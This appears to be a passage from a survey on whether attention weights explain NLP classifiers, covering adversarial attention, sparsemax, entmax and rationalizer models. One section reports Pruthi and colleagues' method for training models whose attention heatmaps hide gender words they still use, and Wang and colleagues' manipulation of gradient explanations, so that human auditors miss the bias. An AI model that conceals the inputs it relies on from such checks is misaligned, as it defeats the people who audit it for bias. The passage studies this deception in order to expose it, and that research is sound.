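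Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the experiment and found it hard to draw conclusions from. The adversary learns to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes. Tutek and Šnajder suspect that copying the mistakes pushes it towards similar patterns in the data and thus similar attention. If so, a model trained on the true labels could differ more, and the test understates how much the weights can vary. They also object that a large divergence does not show whether the new weights are absurd or just another sensible reading. For example, moving all the weight from "dull" to "boring" in a review that contains both words would count as maximal divergence.

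### Lending the weights to a simpler network

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the LSTM's attention weights and fixed them in a network with Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, which processes each word separately. They used these weights during both training and testing. For comparison, they also gave the network uniform weights, weights it learned itself, and weights from an adversary trained with μ = 0.001. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

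| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-by-word network does better on all four datasets with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it even does better than the LSTM with uniform weights, although by only 0.002 on SST. This is the best evidence in the paper that attention weights are not arbitrary. It also complements the experiment in which Jain and colleagues gave an LSTM weights from a logistic regression, with little loss of accuracy. Weights from a simple model can work in a recurrent one, and vice versa, presumably because both pick out words that are informative about the label.

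The test does not show whether the LSTM relied on those words. It scores the borrowed weights against correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep out of tests of faithfulness, since words that are useful for the task need not be the ones a particular model used. The weights may also contain information about context. An LSTM that has read "not good" can give "good" a low weight, and the simple network then benefits from a negation it could not have detected itself.

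The adversary's weights are nearly useless to the simple network on SST and IMDB, where labelling every text positive would give an F1 of about 0.67. But the IMDB adversary scored 0.905 with the same weights, so its LSTM must have put relevant information into the hidden states at positions whose own words reveal little. The weights may then correctly show which hidden states the adversary used, and the mistake is to highlight the words at those positions as the explanation.

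Anaemia is the exception, with 0.932 from the adversary and 0.931 from the ordinary model. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases and to a few indicative words that any good set of weights must include. The anaemia adversary also stayed closer to the original, with a divergence of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere.

### Models trained to hide what they use

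The adversaries above are trained to differ from another model in any way they can. A dishonest developer would want something more specific, a heatmap that leaves out the embarrassing words. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested whether this is possible. They had in mind checks like that of De-Arteaga and colleagues, who had used the attention on words such as "she" and "he" to see whether models that predict people's occupations were biased.

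The method adds one term to the ordinary training loss. If s is the total attention on the words to hide, the term is

−μ ln(1 − s)

With μ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when the forbidden words receive half the attention and about 0.01 when they receive one per cent. It does not discourage the model from using those words, and the rest of the loss still rewards accurate predictions.

Pruthi and colleagues chose four tasks in which certain words are needed for the best accuracy. The first is telling surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data the researchers skewed so that gender words help. The second is identifying a person's gender from a biography, where the pronouns determine the label by construction. The third combines a film review with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence and forbids attention to the review. The fourth is predicting admission to graduate school from reference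 letters, with attention to the applicant's rank and percentile forbidden. The table shows the results for the LSTM with μ = 1 as percentages.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention on the words | Penalised accuracy | Penalised attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | under 0.01 |
| Gender | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
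| Review with distractor | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| Reference letters | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | under 0.01 |

The deception works completely on the two sets of biographies. Accuracy remains well above what a model can achieve without the gender words, so the penalised model must still be using them, even though a heatmap would not highlight them.

It works less well on the other tasks. On the film reviews, the LSTM loses 16 points, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to satisfy both demands. On the letters, accuracy drops to the level of a model that was never given the ranks, so this LSTM may have stopped using them. A weaker penalty keeps accuracy at 76.9 per cent but reduces the attention on the ranks only from 4.9 to 3.9 per cent.

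The larger BERT, a pretrained Transformer, by contrast lost little accuracy on the film reviews. It went from 90.8 to 90.2 per cent, while the highest share of attention that any head gave to the review fell from 96.2 per cent to below 0.001. Pruthi and colleagues stopped the forbidden words and the rest of the text from exchanging information in every layer, and manipulated only the attention from the position that feeds the classifier.

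They also tried the method on tasks that produce text, where attention is supposed to align output words with input words. A model trained to reverse a sequence still got 99.8 per cent of the items right with only 0.01 per cent of its attention on the correct input items. In English–German translation, cutting the attention on the aligned words from 20.6 to 7.0 per cent lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, only from 24.4 to 23.7. Cutting it to 1.1 per cent lowered BLEU to 20.6. The translation result gives some support to the older view that attention is more trustworthy as an alignment than as a reason for a label, but the reversal result goes against it.

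### How the hidden words still reach the output

To find out how the penalised models got round the restriction, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training. The LSTM still identified the gender in over 99 per cent of biographies, because its recurrent connections had already carried the information to neighbouring positions.

A model without an encoder, whose attention applies directly to the word vectors, fell to about 50 per cent under the same treatment. During training, it had compensated differently, by making the vectors of the forbidden words much longer. In "what a dull film", "dull" contributes 0.58 × (−2.5) = −1.45 to the score. With an attention weight of 0.01, it would contribute the same amount if its hidden state were 58 times as long.

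The two workarounds need different checks. Multiplying each weight by the size of its vector would reveal the long vectors, but not information that has moved to another position. Detecting moved information requires a test on the input itself, such as leave-one-out.

### Whether readers are fooled

Three graduate students unfamiliar with the research looked at heatmaps for the occupation task, with 50 biographies for each of three models. They thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions, but did not think it had influenced any by the penalised model or by an adversary trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method.

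The readers also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary heatmaps scored 3.00, the penalised ones 2.67 and the adversary's 1.00. The adversary usually put all its weight on a single uninformative word, which looked wrong to them. The penalised model still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine".

Three readers is a very small sample, although they agreed almost perfectly. No one established how many of the 150 predictions depended on gender, so the 66 per cent may be too high or too low. But "never" cannot be the right answer for the penalised model in general, because an LSTM loses about three points of accuracy on this task without gender words. The study measures plausibility, which is the right measure for testing whether an unfaithful heatmap would deceive a reader.

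### Ordinary models and misleading ones

The results for ordinary training in the deception experiments are quite favourable to attention. Gender words make up 6.5 per cent of the text in the occupation task and received 50.3 per cent of the LSTM's attention. In the gender task, they make up 7.6 per cent of the text and received 96.8 per cent of the attention. Someone who inspected these models' attention would have found the words that the predictions depended on. Attention would have pointed less clearly to the ranks in the reference letters, which make up 1.6 per cent of the text and received 4.9 per cent of the attention.

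The penalised models show that an accurate classifier can have attention weights that do not reveal which words it uses, but not how often this happens without deliberate training. Ordinary training does not reward low attention on influential words, but it does not require the attention on a word to reflect that word's influence either. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that any insight attention offers depends on knowing the model's training objective.

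The argument from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries has a similar gap. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such counterexamples rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Pruthi and colleagues' results make this hard to believe. On the text-generation tasks, penalised models that differed only in their random seed learned different workarounds. Some shifted their attention by one or two positions, while others put all of it on the first hidden state. An adversary with a different heatmap may likewise compute its predictions differently, in which case each heatmap could be faithful to its own model.

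*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, a mathematical study from 2024, notes that neither side of the debate has definitive theoretical support and that both rely mainly on experiments. Without a theory to predict which models have trustworthy weights, researchers have to test each case. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) warn against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourage researchers to run the tests on their own task and data.

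Developers can do this with models they trained themselves. A regulator who receives a finished model from a company is in a weaker position, and replacing attention with gradients would not solve the problem. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues merged a BERT sentiment classifier with a small network built to distort its gradients. The first word of the sentence then had the largest gradient score in 99.5 per cent of cases, up from 8.3 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 93 per cent.

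## How sparsemax and related functions set attention weights to zero

The experiments on both sides of the dispute used softmax, which produces a long tail of small weights. In Serrano and Smith's tests, this tail was often enough to keep the model's decision the same. A function that sets some weights to exactly zero removes the tail. The hidden state at a position with zero weight adds nothing to the context vector, and the positions with nonzero weight form a rationale without anyone choosing a cut-off. Martins and Astudillo (2016) introduced such a function for attention, sparsemax, in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, and most later ones modify it.

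### The nearest point of the simplex

A set of n attention weights is a point whose n coordinates are nonnegative and sum to 1. These points form the probability simplex, which is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) for two words and a triangle for three. At a corner of the triangle, one word has all the weight, and along an edge, one word has a weight of zero.

The scores z are also a point with n coordinates, but it usually lies outside the simplex. Sparsemax returns the point of the simplex that is nearest to it:

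sparsemax(z) = argmin_a Σ_i (a_i − z_i)², with a in the simplex

Sparsemax returns the point nearest to the attention scores among all sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1. This point is often on an edge or at a corner of that set, where some weights are zero. With two words, let t be the first word's score minus the second's. Sparsemax gives the first word a weight of (1 + t)/2 when t is between −1 and 1, and a weight of 1 when t is larger, so the second word gets zero. Softmax gives the first word 0.73 at t = 1, and its weight approaches 1 as t grows but never reaches it.

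For more words, a Lagrange multiplier τ can enforce the condition that the weights sum to 1. Setting the derivative of ½ Σ_i (a_i − z_i)² + τ(Σ_i a_i − 1) to zero gives a_i = z_i − τ for every word with a positive weight. A word whose score is below τ would get a negative weight from this formula, which the simplex does not allow, so its weight is zero. The solution is therefore

a_i = [z_i − τ]₊

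where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising τ lowers the total of the weights, so exactly one value of τ makes them sum to 1.

### Finding the threshold

If the support contains k words, adding up their weights and setting the total to 1 gives

τ = (sum of the k scores in the support − 1)/k

Sparsemax never gives a higher-scoring word less weight than a lower-scoring one, so the support always consists of the k highest scores, and only k is unknown. Martins and Astudillo give a simple procedure. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, as z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ …, and take the largest k for which

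1 + k z₍ₖ₎ > z₍₁₎ + … + z₍ₖ₎

Then compute τ, subtract it from every score and replace negative results with zero. Rearranging the inequality makes it easier to interpret:

(z₍₁₎ − z₍ₖ₎) + (z₍₂₎ − z₍ₖ₎) + … + (z₍ₖ₋₁₎ − z₍ₖ₎) < 1

A word belongs to the support if the leads of all the higher-scoring words over it add up to less than 1.

In another invented review, "dull, slow film overall", the words have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4. "Dull" scores 0.3 higher than "slow", which is less than 1, so "slow" is in the support. The gaps between "film" and the higher-scoring words are 0.9 and 0.6, which add up to 1.5. For "overall", the gaps add up to 3.6. Both totals exceed 1, so neither word is in the support. With k = 2, the threshold is τ = (1.2 + 0.9 − 1)/2 = 0.55, and the weights are (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0). Softmax gives about (0.43, 0.32, 0.17, 0.09) for the same scores.

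In the earlier review, "what a dull film", "dull" scored 2 and "film" scored 1. Because the gap is exactly 1, sparsemax gives "dull" all the weight, and the context vector is the hidden state of "dull". With the same hidden states and output layer, the predicted probability that the review is positive falls from 0.18 to 0.08.

Martins and Astudillo show that sparsemax, like softmax, depends only on the differences between scores, preserves the order of the scores and gives equal weights to equal scores. For two words in the support, the gap in sparsemax weights equals the gap in scores, which is 0.3 for "dull" and "slow". With softmax, the gap in weights is at most half the gap in scores, and for these two words it is 0.11.

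Text length also affects whether a word gets zero weight, because every higher-scoring word adds its lead over that word to the total. Sparsemax gives nonzero weight to all 179 words of an average IMDB review only if the lowest score is less than 1/179, or about 0.006, below the mean score. Some words in a long text will therefore get zero weight unless the model scores all the words almost identically.

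### The gradient at an excluded word

Training adjusts the scores by following derivatives, so it matters how each weight responds to each score. Within the support, a_i = z_i − τ. A small increase in any score z_j in the support raises τ by 1/k of that increase, since τ depends on the mean of those k scores. Scores outside the support do not enter τ at all. The table of derivatives, or Jacobian, is therefore

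∂a_i/∂z_j = 1 − 1/k if i = j and the word is in the support

∂a_i/∂z_j = −1/k if i and j are different words in the support

∂a_i/∂z_j = 0 if either word is outside the support

Raising the score of "dull" by 0.1 raises its sparsemax weight by 0.05 and lowers that of "slow" by the same amount. The derivatives of a softmax weight are a_i(1 − a_i) for the word's own score and −a_i a_j for another word's score, and these are never zero. Raising the score of "film" by 0.1 adds about 0.014 to its softmax weight, but its sparsemax weight stays at zero until its score passes 0.55.

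If giving more weight to "film" would improve the model's prediction for this review, training with softmax raises the score of "film" a little. With sparsemax, that score gets no training signal, because a tiny change in it doesn't affect the output. The hidden state at "film" gets no direct signal either, because it is multiplied by zero, but in an LSTM it can still get one through its connections to neighbouring positions.

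"Film" may not stay excluded, because the same parameters score every word in every text. An update that comes from "dull", or from another review, can also raise the score of "film" above the threshold. But that change does not depend on how useful "film" would be in this review. If only one word is in the support (k = 1), the whole Jacobian is zero, so no score in that text gets any gradient, though the rest of the model can still learn from the text.

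In *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), Peters, Niculae and Martins proved that the same holds for a broad class of sparse weighting functions. Lowering the score of a word that already has zero weight doesn't change the best solution, so the derivative from that side is zero. Wherever the function is differentiable, the derivative from the other side must also be zero.

Sparsemax is not differentiable at scores where a word is about to enter or leave the support. If the score of "film" were exactly 0.55, lowering it would change nothing, while raising it would give "film" some weight. At such points, Martins and Astudillo use any of the derivatives that hold nearby.

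### The cost of a sparse function

Finding the threshold by sorting the n scores takes time proportional to n log n, but more elaborate algorithms take time proportional to n, as softmax does. The backward step of training takes less computation. Let v_i be the derivative of the training loss with respect to the weight a_i. For each word in the support, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is v_i minus the unweighted average of v over the support. For all other words it is zero. Once the forward step has found the support, this calculation takes only k steps, where k is the number of words in the support, while softmax requires a similar calculation for all n words.

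These counts do not determine actual speed, because graphics processors are less suited to sorting than to simple arithmetic. Martins and Astudillo listed this as a possible disadvantage. In *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, Niculae and Blondel (2017) ran the sorting step on an ordinary processor and the rest of a translation model on a graphics processor. Their pipeline still handled about three quarters as many words per second as the softmax version. The problem is greater in Transformers with long inputs. According to *AdaSplash* (2025), these spend much of their time repeatedly reading from slow memory to find the threshold.

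### Entmax, between softmax and sparsemax

Softmax and sparsemax look unrelated, but they solve almost the same problem. Softmax gives the weights that maximise

Σ_i a_i z_i + H(a), where H(a) = −Σ_i a_i ln a_i

The sum is largest when the top-scoring word has all the weight. H is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when the weights are equal, so the solution is a compromise between the two. Expanding the square in the definition of sparsemax gives Σ a_i² − 2 Σ a_i z_i + Σ z_i². The last term does not depend on the weights, so sparsemax maximises

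Σ_i a_i z_i − ½ Σ_i a_i²

This is the same trade-off, but a different term favors spreading the weight. Since the weights sum to 1, adding the constant ½ turns that term into ½ Σ a_i(1 − a_i), known as the Gini entropy.

Peters and colleagues filled in the range between the two with a family of entropies that the physicist Constantino Tsallis had proposed in 1988. Entmax gives the weights that maximise

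Σ_i a_i z_i + H_α(a), where H_α(a) = Σ_i (a_i − a_i^α) / (α(α − 1))

At α = 2 this is the Gini entropy, so 2-entmax is sparsemax. The formula is undefined at α = 1, but its limit there is the Shannon entropy, so 1-entmax is softmax. In *Sparse Text Generation*, a 2020 paper on sampling text with entmax, infinite α corresponds to picking only the top-scoring word.

Of these functions, only softmax never gives a word zero weight, because the Shannon entropy has an infinite slope at zero. Giving a word some weight is therefore always worthwhile, however low its score. For α above 1, the entropy's slope at zero is finite, 1/(α(α − 1)), so a low enough score outweighs it and the word gets zero weight.

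The solution again has a threshold:

a_i = [(α − 1)z_i − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1))

For α = 1.5, this means halving the scores, subtracting τ and squaring what remains. In "dull, slow film overall", the halved scores are 0.6, 0.45, 0.15 and −0.2. If the support contains the top three words, their weights sum to 1 when

(0.6 − τ)² + (0.45 − τ)² + (0.15 − τ)² = 1

The relevant solution of this quadratic equation is τ = −0.146. It lies between the halved scores of "film" and "overall", which confirms that exactly three words have nonzero weight. The weights are about (0.56, 0.36, 0.09, 0), so 1.5-entmax keeps "film", which sparsemax drops, but still gives "overall" zero weight.

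Peters and colleagues turned this calculation into an exact algorithm for α = 1.5, which tries each support size in turn. For other values of α there may be no exact formula, so they search for τ by repeatedly halving an interval that must contain it. At the lower end, τ is 1 below the largest scaled score, so the top word alone gets a weight of 1 and the total is at least 1. At the upper end, τ is n^(1 − α) below the largest scaled score, so no word gets more than 1/n and the total is at most 1. In our example the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.1. Its midpoint, −0.15, gives a total of 1.01, so τ must be slightly higher. After ten halvings the interval is 0.0005 wide.

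On a single graphics processor, a German–English translation model processed about 14,500 words per second with softmax, 13,000 with the exact 1.5-entmax algorithm and 10,500 with the halving search. The same paper reports how many source positions received non-zero attention for each translated word. With softmax, all of them did, an average of 24.25, compared with 5.55 for 1.5-entmax and 3.75 for sparsemax.

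The value of α also determines how far the top word's score must exceed the others before that word gets all the weight. With two words, the required gap is 1/(α − 1), which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for 1.5-entmax. The gap grows without limit as α approaches 1.

Besides allowing more words, a value of α below 2 makes the gradient more informative. The sparsemax Jacobian depends only on which words are in the support. Peters and colleagues point out that it is the same for weights of (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), although the model is nearly certain in one case and undecided in the other. In general, if s_i = a_i^(2 − α) inside the support and 0 outside it, the entmax Jacobian is

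∂a_i/∂z_j = s_i − s_i²/Σ_l s_l if i = j, and −s_i s_j/Σ_l s_l otherwise

With sparsemax, the top word's weight rises by 0.5 per unit of its score, whether nearly all the weight is on that word or the weight is evenly split. With 1.5-entmax, it rises by 0.09 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. Words with zero weight still get no gradient from α-entmax for any α above 1.

### Sparsegen and the scale of the scores

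In *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018) wanted an explicit control over how many words receive weight. Their sparsegen adds a term to the sparsemax problem:

sparsegen(z) = argmin_a Σ_i (a_i − g_i(z))² − λ Σ_i a_i², with a in the simplex and λ < 1

The function g can transform the scores first. A positive λ makes the extra term favour a large sum of squared weights, which is highest when one word has all the weight. A negative λ favours spreading the weight.

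With g(z) = z, completing the square shows what λ does. Expanding the squares and collecting the terms in a_i² gives

(1 − λ) Σ a_i² − 2 Σ a_i z_i + Σ z_i²

= (1 − λ) Σ (a_i − z_i/(1 − λ))² + terms that do not depend on a

Since 1 − λ is positive, minimising this means finding the point of the simplex nearest to z/(1 − λ). Therefore

sparsegen(z) = sparsemax(z/(1 − λ))

So sparsegen is sparsemax with a temperature of 1 − λ, meaning that it divides all the scores by 1 − λ before finding the nearest point. As λ approaches 1, the gaps between scores grow until the top word has all the weight. As λ falls towards minus infinity, the gaps shrink and the weights become equal. The paper reverses these two limits in one sentence but gives them correctly in its later discussion.

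The table shows the effect on the four scores from before, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4.

| λ | Scores divided by | dull | slow | film | overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 0.425 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0 (sparsemax) | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule about leads explains the values of λ at which words drop out. Dividing the scores by 1 − λ affects the support in the same way as changing the limit on the total lead from 1 to 1 − λ. "Overall" therefore stays in the support only if 1 − λ is above 3.6, "film" only if it is above 1.5, and "slow" only if it is above 0.3. At λ = −1, the weights are close to those of 1.5-entmax, so changing the temperature can have much the same effect as changing α.

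Earlier papers had used the same control under other names. Niculae and Blondel divided the scores by a parameter γ, which corresponds to 1 − λ, but left γ at 1 in their experiments. Martins and Astudillo multiplied the scores by a constant when they used sparsemax to predict several labels at once, so that fewer labels would receive any probability.

The number of words in a sparse rationale therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the text, and training sets that scale. In the additive score function, v multiplies everything else, so doubling v doubles every score, which has the same effect as raising λ from 0 to 0.5. Training could in principle cancel any fixed λ by rescaling v, but Laha and colleagues found that larger values of λ gave sparser attention on average over their test data.

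This limits what a reader can infer from the length of a rationale. Two models could rank the words of "dull, slow film overall" in the same order, with score gaps in the same proportions, yet one could give a one-word rationale and the other could include all four words. A one-word rationale may mean that only one word matters, or just that the model's scores are large. The scale of the scores also affects softmax weights, but it changes only how darkly each word is highlighted and never removes a word.

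Removing the dependence on scale altogether is unattractive because, as Laha and colleagues note, any weighting function that ignores scale must be undefined when all the scores are zero and unstable near that point. Their compromise, sparsehourglass, has a parameter that moves it between ignoring the scale of the scores and ignoring a constant added to all of them. *r-softmax* (Bałazy, Struski and colleagues, 2023) instead modifies softmax so that the user controls the sparsity rate directly.

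### Contiguous spans and capped weights

Sparsemax uses only the scores, so it can pick words that are far apart in the text. Niculae and Blondel's fusedmax favours contiguous spans by penalising differences between neighbouring weights. It minimises

½ Σ_i (a_i − z_i)² + κ Σ_i |a_(i+1) − a_i|, with a in the simplex

The calculation first smooths the scores with an exact algorithm from signal processing, which pulls neighbouring scores together until some become equal. Sparsemax then turns the smoothed scores into weights. With κ = 0.3, smoothing changes our four scores to (0.9, 0.9, 0.3, −0.1), and the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so "dull" and "slow" form a span with equal weight. With κ = 0.1, the value Niculae and Blondel used in their experiments, the two words have different weights, 0.6 and 0.4. A related function, oscarmax, encourages groups of words to have equal weights wherever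 they appear in the text.

Equal weights make a span easy to mark, but they hide any differences in score between its words. A word can also receive a nonzero weight because its neighbours score highly.

Constrained sparsemax addresses a problem in translation, where a model may return to the same source word and translate it twice. In *Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins (2018) gave each source word a budget of attention for the whole translation. At each step, the word's weight cannot exceed what is left of its budget, u_i. The function finds the nearest point of the simplex that respects these caps, and the solution is

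a_i = max(0, min(u_i, z_i − τ))

Their illustration has three source words, each with an attention budget of 1. At the first step the scores are (1.2, 0.8, −0.2), which give weights of (0.7, 0.3, 0). At the second step the scores are (0.7, 0.9, 0.1). Plain sparsemax would give (0.4, 0.6, 0), but the first word has only 0.3 of its budget left, so the weights are (0.3, 0.7, 0). This uses up the budgets of the first two words, so at the third step all the attention goes to the third word.

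A zero in constrained sparsemax can therefore mean that a word has used up its budget, even if its score is high. The other functions give a word zero weight only because of how its score, or smoothed score, compares with the rest. To interpret a constrained sparsemax rationale at a single step, a reader also needs to know the caps.

### Keeping the top k softmax weights instead

A simpler way to get a short list of words is to compute softmax weights, keep the k largest and set the others to zero. With k = 2, this method keeps "dull" and "slow" in our example, the same words as sparsemax. Rescaling their weights to sum to 1 gives (0.57, 0.43, 0, 0).

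If someone truncates the attention weights only for display, the model still uses the removed weights in its prediction. Here the heatmap would leave out "film" and "overall", whose hidden states make up 26 per cent of the weighted average. Truncating the weights inside a trained model removes this mismatch, but the output layer then receives context vectors unlike those it was trained on, so its predictions may change. With sparsemax, the heatmap shows the same weights that the model uses in its computation, including the zeros.

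Training with truncation from the start avoids both problems but makes the weights jump. Suppose "slow" has a score of 0.9 and the score of "film" rises from 0.3 until it just passes it. With k = 2, the weight of "film" jumps from zero to 0.43, and the weight of "slow" drops from 0.43 to zero. With sparsemax, "film" gains weight gradually once its score passes 0.55, and when the two scores meet, both words have a weight of 0.23. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) gives these jumps as the reason top-k attention can be unstable in training.

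Top-k truncation also keeps the same number of words in every text, which is a drawback if the classification of one review depends on a single word and that of another on ten. Sparsemax and entmax let the number vary between texts, but it also depends on the scale of the scores. A fixed k has an advantage when comparing two models, since neither can produce a longer rationale just because its scores are smaller.

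## The case that sparse attention gives usable rationales

Martins and Astudillo presented sparsemax partly as a way to make models easier to interpret. For attention, their evidence was one experiment on SNLI, a dataset of premises paired with hypotheses that may or may not follow from them. A recurrent network with attention over the premise labelled 82.08 per cent of the test pairs correctly with softmax and 82.20 per cent with sparsemax. Without attention, it labelled 80.99 per cent correctly.

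Sparsemax's lead of 0.12 points amounts to about 12 of the 9,824 test pairs, and softmax was ahead on the development set by 82.86 to 82.52. The two are effectively tied, which is enough to show that zero attention weights reduce accuracy little, if at all, on this task.

The evidence on interpretability was thinner. Martins and Astudillo printed four sentence pairs with the selected premise words in bold and called the selection "compact and more interpretable". In one pair, the premise was "A young girl wearing a pink coat plays with a yellow toy golf club" and the hypothesis was that a girl is wearing a blue jacket. Sparsemax selected "a pink coat" and "yellow", and the network correctly predicted a contradiction. A person would have marked "a pink coat" too. "Yellow" describes the golf club, and we can't tell whether it affected the prediction, because Martins and Astudillo did not test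 faithfulness.

### Selection as part of the model

Four years later, Treviso and Martins (2020) made a fuller argument in *The Explanation Game*. They start from feature selection, the older problem of choosing which inputs a statistical model should use, and borrow Guyon and Elisseeff's classification of its methods.

Wrapper methods select features by rerunning the model on different subsets of them. Leave-one-out similarly reruns the model on a single text with one word removed at a time. Filter methods score every feature and keep those above a cut-off, for example by ranking words by gradient or keeping the top softmax weights. Embedded methods make the selection part of training. The standard example is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

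Treviso and Martins class sparse attention as an embedded method of feature selection, because the classifier uses the zero weights when it makes its prediction. They argue that this favours faithfulness, since the mechanism that explains the decision also influences it. The analogy with sparse linear models holds for training, but a zero attention weight removes only the hidden state at that position, whereas a zero coefficient removes a feature from the linear model altogether.

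### Rationalizers that sample a mask

Other embedded methods competed with sparse attention. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together, a generator and a predictor. The generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being selected. Sampling from these probabilities gives a mask m, where m_t = 1 if word t is selected and 0 otherwise. The predictor then receives only the selected words. Such models are called rationalizers or select-then-predict models.

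The training data contain no rationales. If y is the correct rating and ŷ the predictor's output, the cost of a mask is

(ŷ − y)² + c₁ Σ_t m_t + c₂ Σ_t |m_t − m_(t−1)|

The c₁ term penalises long selections. The c₂ term counts the places where a selection starts or stops, so it favours phrases over scattered words.

A mask of ones and zeros has no useful derivative with respect to the probabilities it was sampled from. Averaging the loss over all possible masks would solve this, but "what a dull film" has 16 masks, and a text of 179 words has 2¹⁷⁹. Lei and colleagues instead sample a few masks and multiply the loss of each by the derivative of its log-probability, a method called REINFORCE. The gradient is correct on average but noisy, because each mask gets a single loss for all its words. If a mask selects "a" and "dull", the same loss adjusts the probabilities of both words, and it takes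 many samples to find out that only "dull" was useful.

The method was tested on beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. For appearance, 96.3 per cent of the words the generator selected fell in the marked sentences, compared with 80.6 per cent of the words with the highest weights in an attention model. For palate, the figures were 80.2 and 65.3 per cent. These results measure plausibility, since they compare the rationales with human annotations.

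Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the draw of ones and zeros with one that has a derivative. The generator outputs two positive numbers, r and s, for each word. A random number u between 0 and 1 then determines the mask value:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/s))^(1/r)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

m = min(1, max(0, t))

The value k follows the Kumaraswamy distribution, which gives the method its name, HardKuma. The second step stretches the range from 0 to 1 into −0.1 to 1.1, the paper's example range. The last step sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With r = s = 0.5, a u of 0.1 gives a mask value of exactly 0, 0.5 gives 0.575 and 0.9 gives exactly 1. Over many draws, about 16 per cent of the mask values are 0 and 21 per cent are 1.

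Because the draw is computed from r and s with ordinary formulas, the gradient can pass through it to the generator without REINFORCE. A value cut off at zero passes on no gradient from the prediction, as with sparsemax, but the next draw for the same word may fall inside the range and pass one on. The probability of a zero also has an exact formula, so training can steer the expected length of the rationale towards a preset share of the text.

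In the HardKuma experiments, 89.8 per cent of the words selected for palate fell in the marked sentences. On SST with all five sentiment classes, HardKuma reached 45.8 per cent accuracy using about 40 per cent of the text. A model that used the full text reached 47.4 per cent, and a REINFORCE model that used about as much text as HardKuma reached 42.2 per cent.

Lei and colleagues' rationalizer and HardKuma are both harder to train than sparse attention. In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) found that the rationalizer needed a laborious search for good settings and tended to select either the whole text or nothing. HardKuma was more stable after careful tuning, but some random seeds still produced empty rationales. Sparsemax involves no sampling and has exact gradients, so it can replace softmax in an existing classifier without other changes.

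### Explanation as a message

To compare these methods, Treviso and Martins treat an explanation as a message. A classifier C makes a prediction for a text, an explainer E picks some of the words, and a reader L, whom they call the layperson, has to guess the classifier's prediction from those words. For N texts, the communication success rate is

CSR = (1/N) Σ_n [C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))]

The bracket is 1 if the two predictions are the same and 0 otherwise. If the classifier rates "what a dull film" as negative and the reader guesses "negative" from the word "dull", the communication succeeds, even if the reviewer liked the film. The measure therefore follows Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendation not to use correct labels.

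In the main experiments, the reader is a linear model that ignores word order and is trained separately on each explainer's messages. Treviso and Martins kept it simple because a more powerful reader might do well even with bad explanations. On SNLI, the reader sees the whole hypothesis and a few words from the premise.

The table shows success rates in per cent for messages of up to 5 words on SST, 4 on SNLI and 10 on the other datasets. The methods in the first four rows explain the same softmax classifier, and the method in the last row explains a separate classifier trained with sparsemax.

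| Explainer | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 69.41 | 67.30 | 92.38 | 58.27 | 75.83 |
| Gradient | 79.35 | 86.30 | 96.49 | 70.54 | 76.74 |
| Erasure | 80.12 | 92.17 | 97.31 | 78.72 | 77.88 |
| Softmax attention | 84.18 | 93.06 | 97.59 | 81.00 | 78.66 |
| Sparsemax attention | 85.23 | 93.34 | 95.92 | 82.50 | 82.89 |

Softmax attention has a higher success rate than the gradient on every dataset. Serrano and Smith usually needed fewer erasures to change a decision when they followed the gradient, but they were measuring which hidden states the decision depends on. The success rate measures which words tell a reader what the decision was, so the two results need not conflict. Treviso and Martins suggest that the words with the strongest local effect on the output are not necessarily the most informative.

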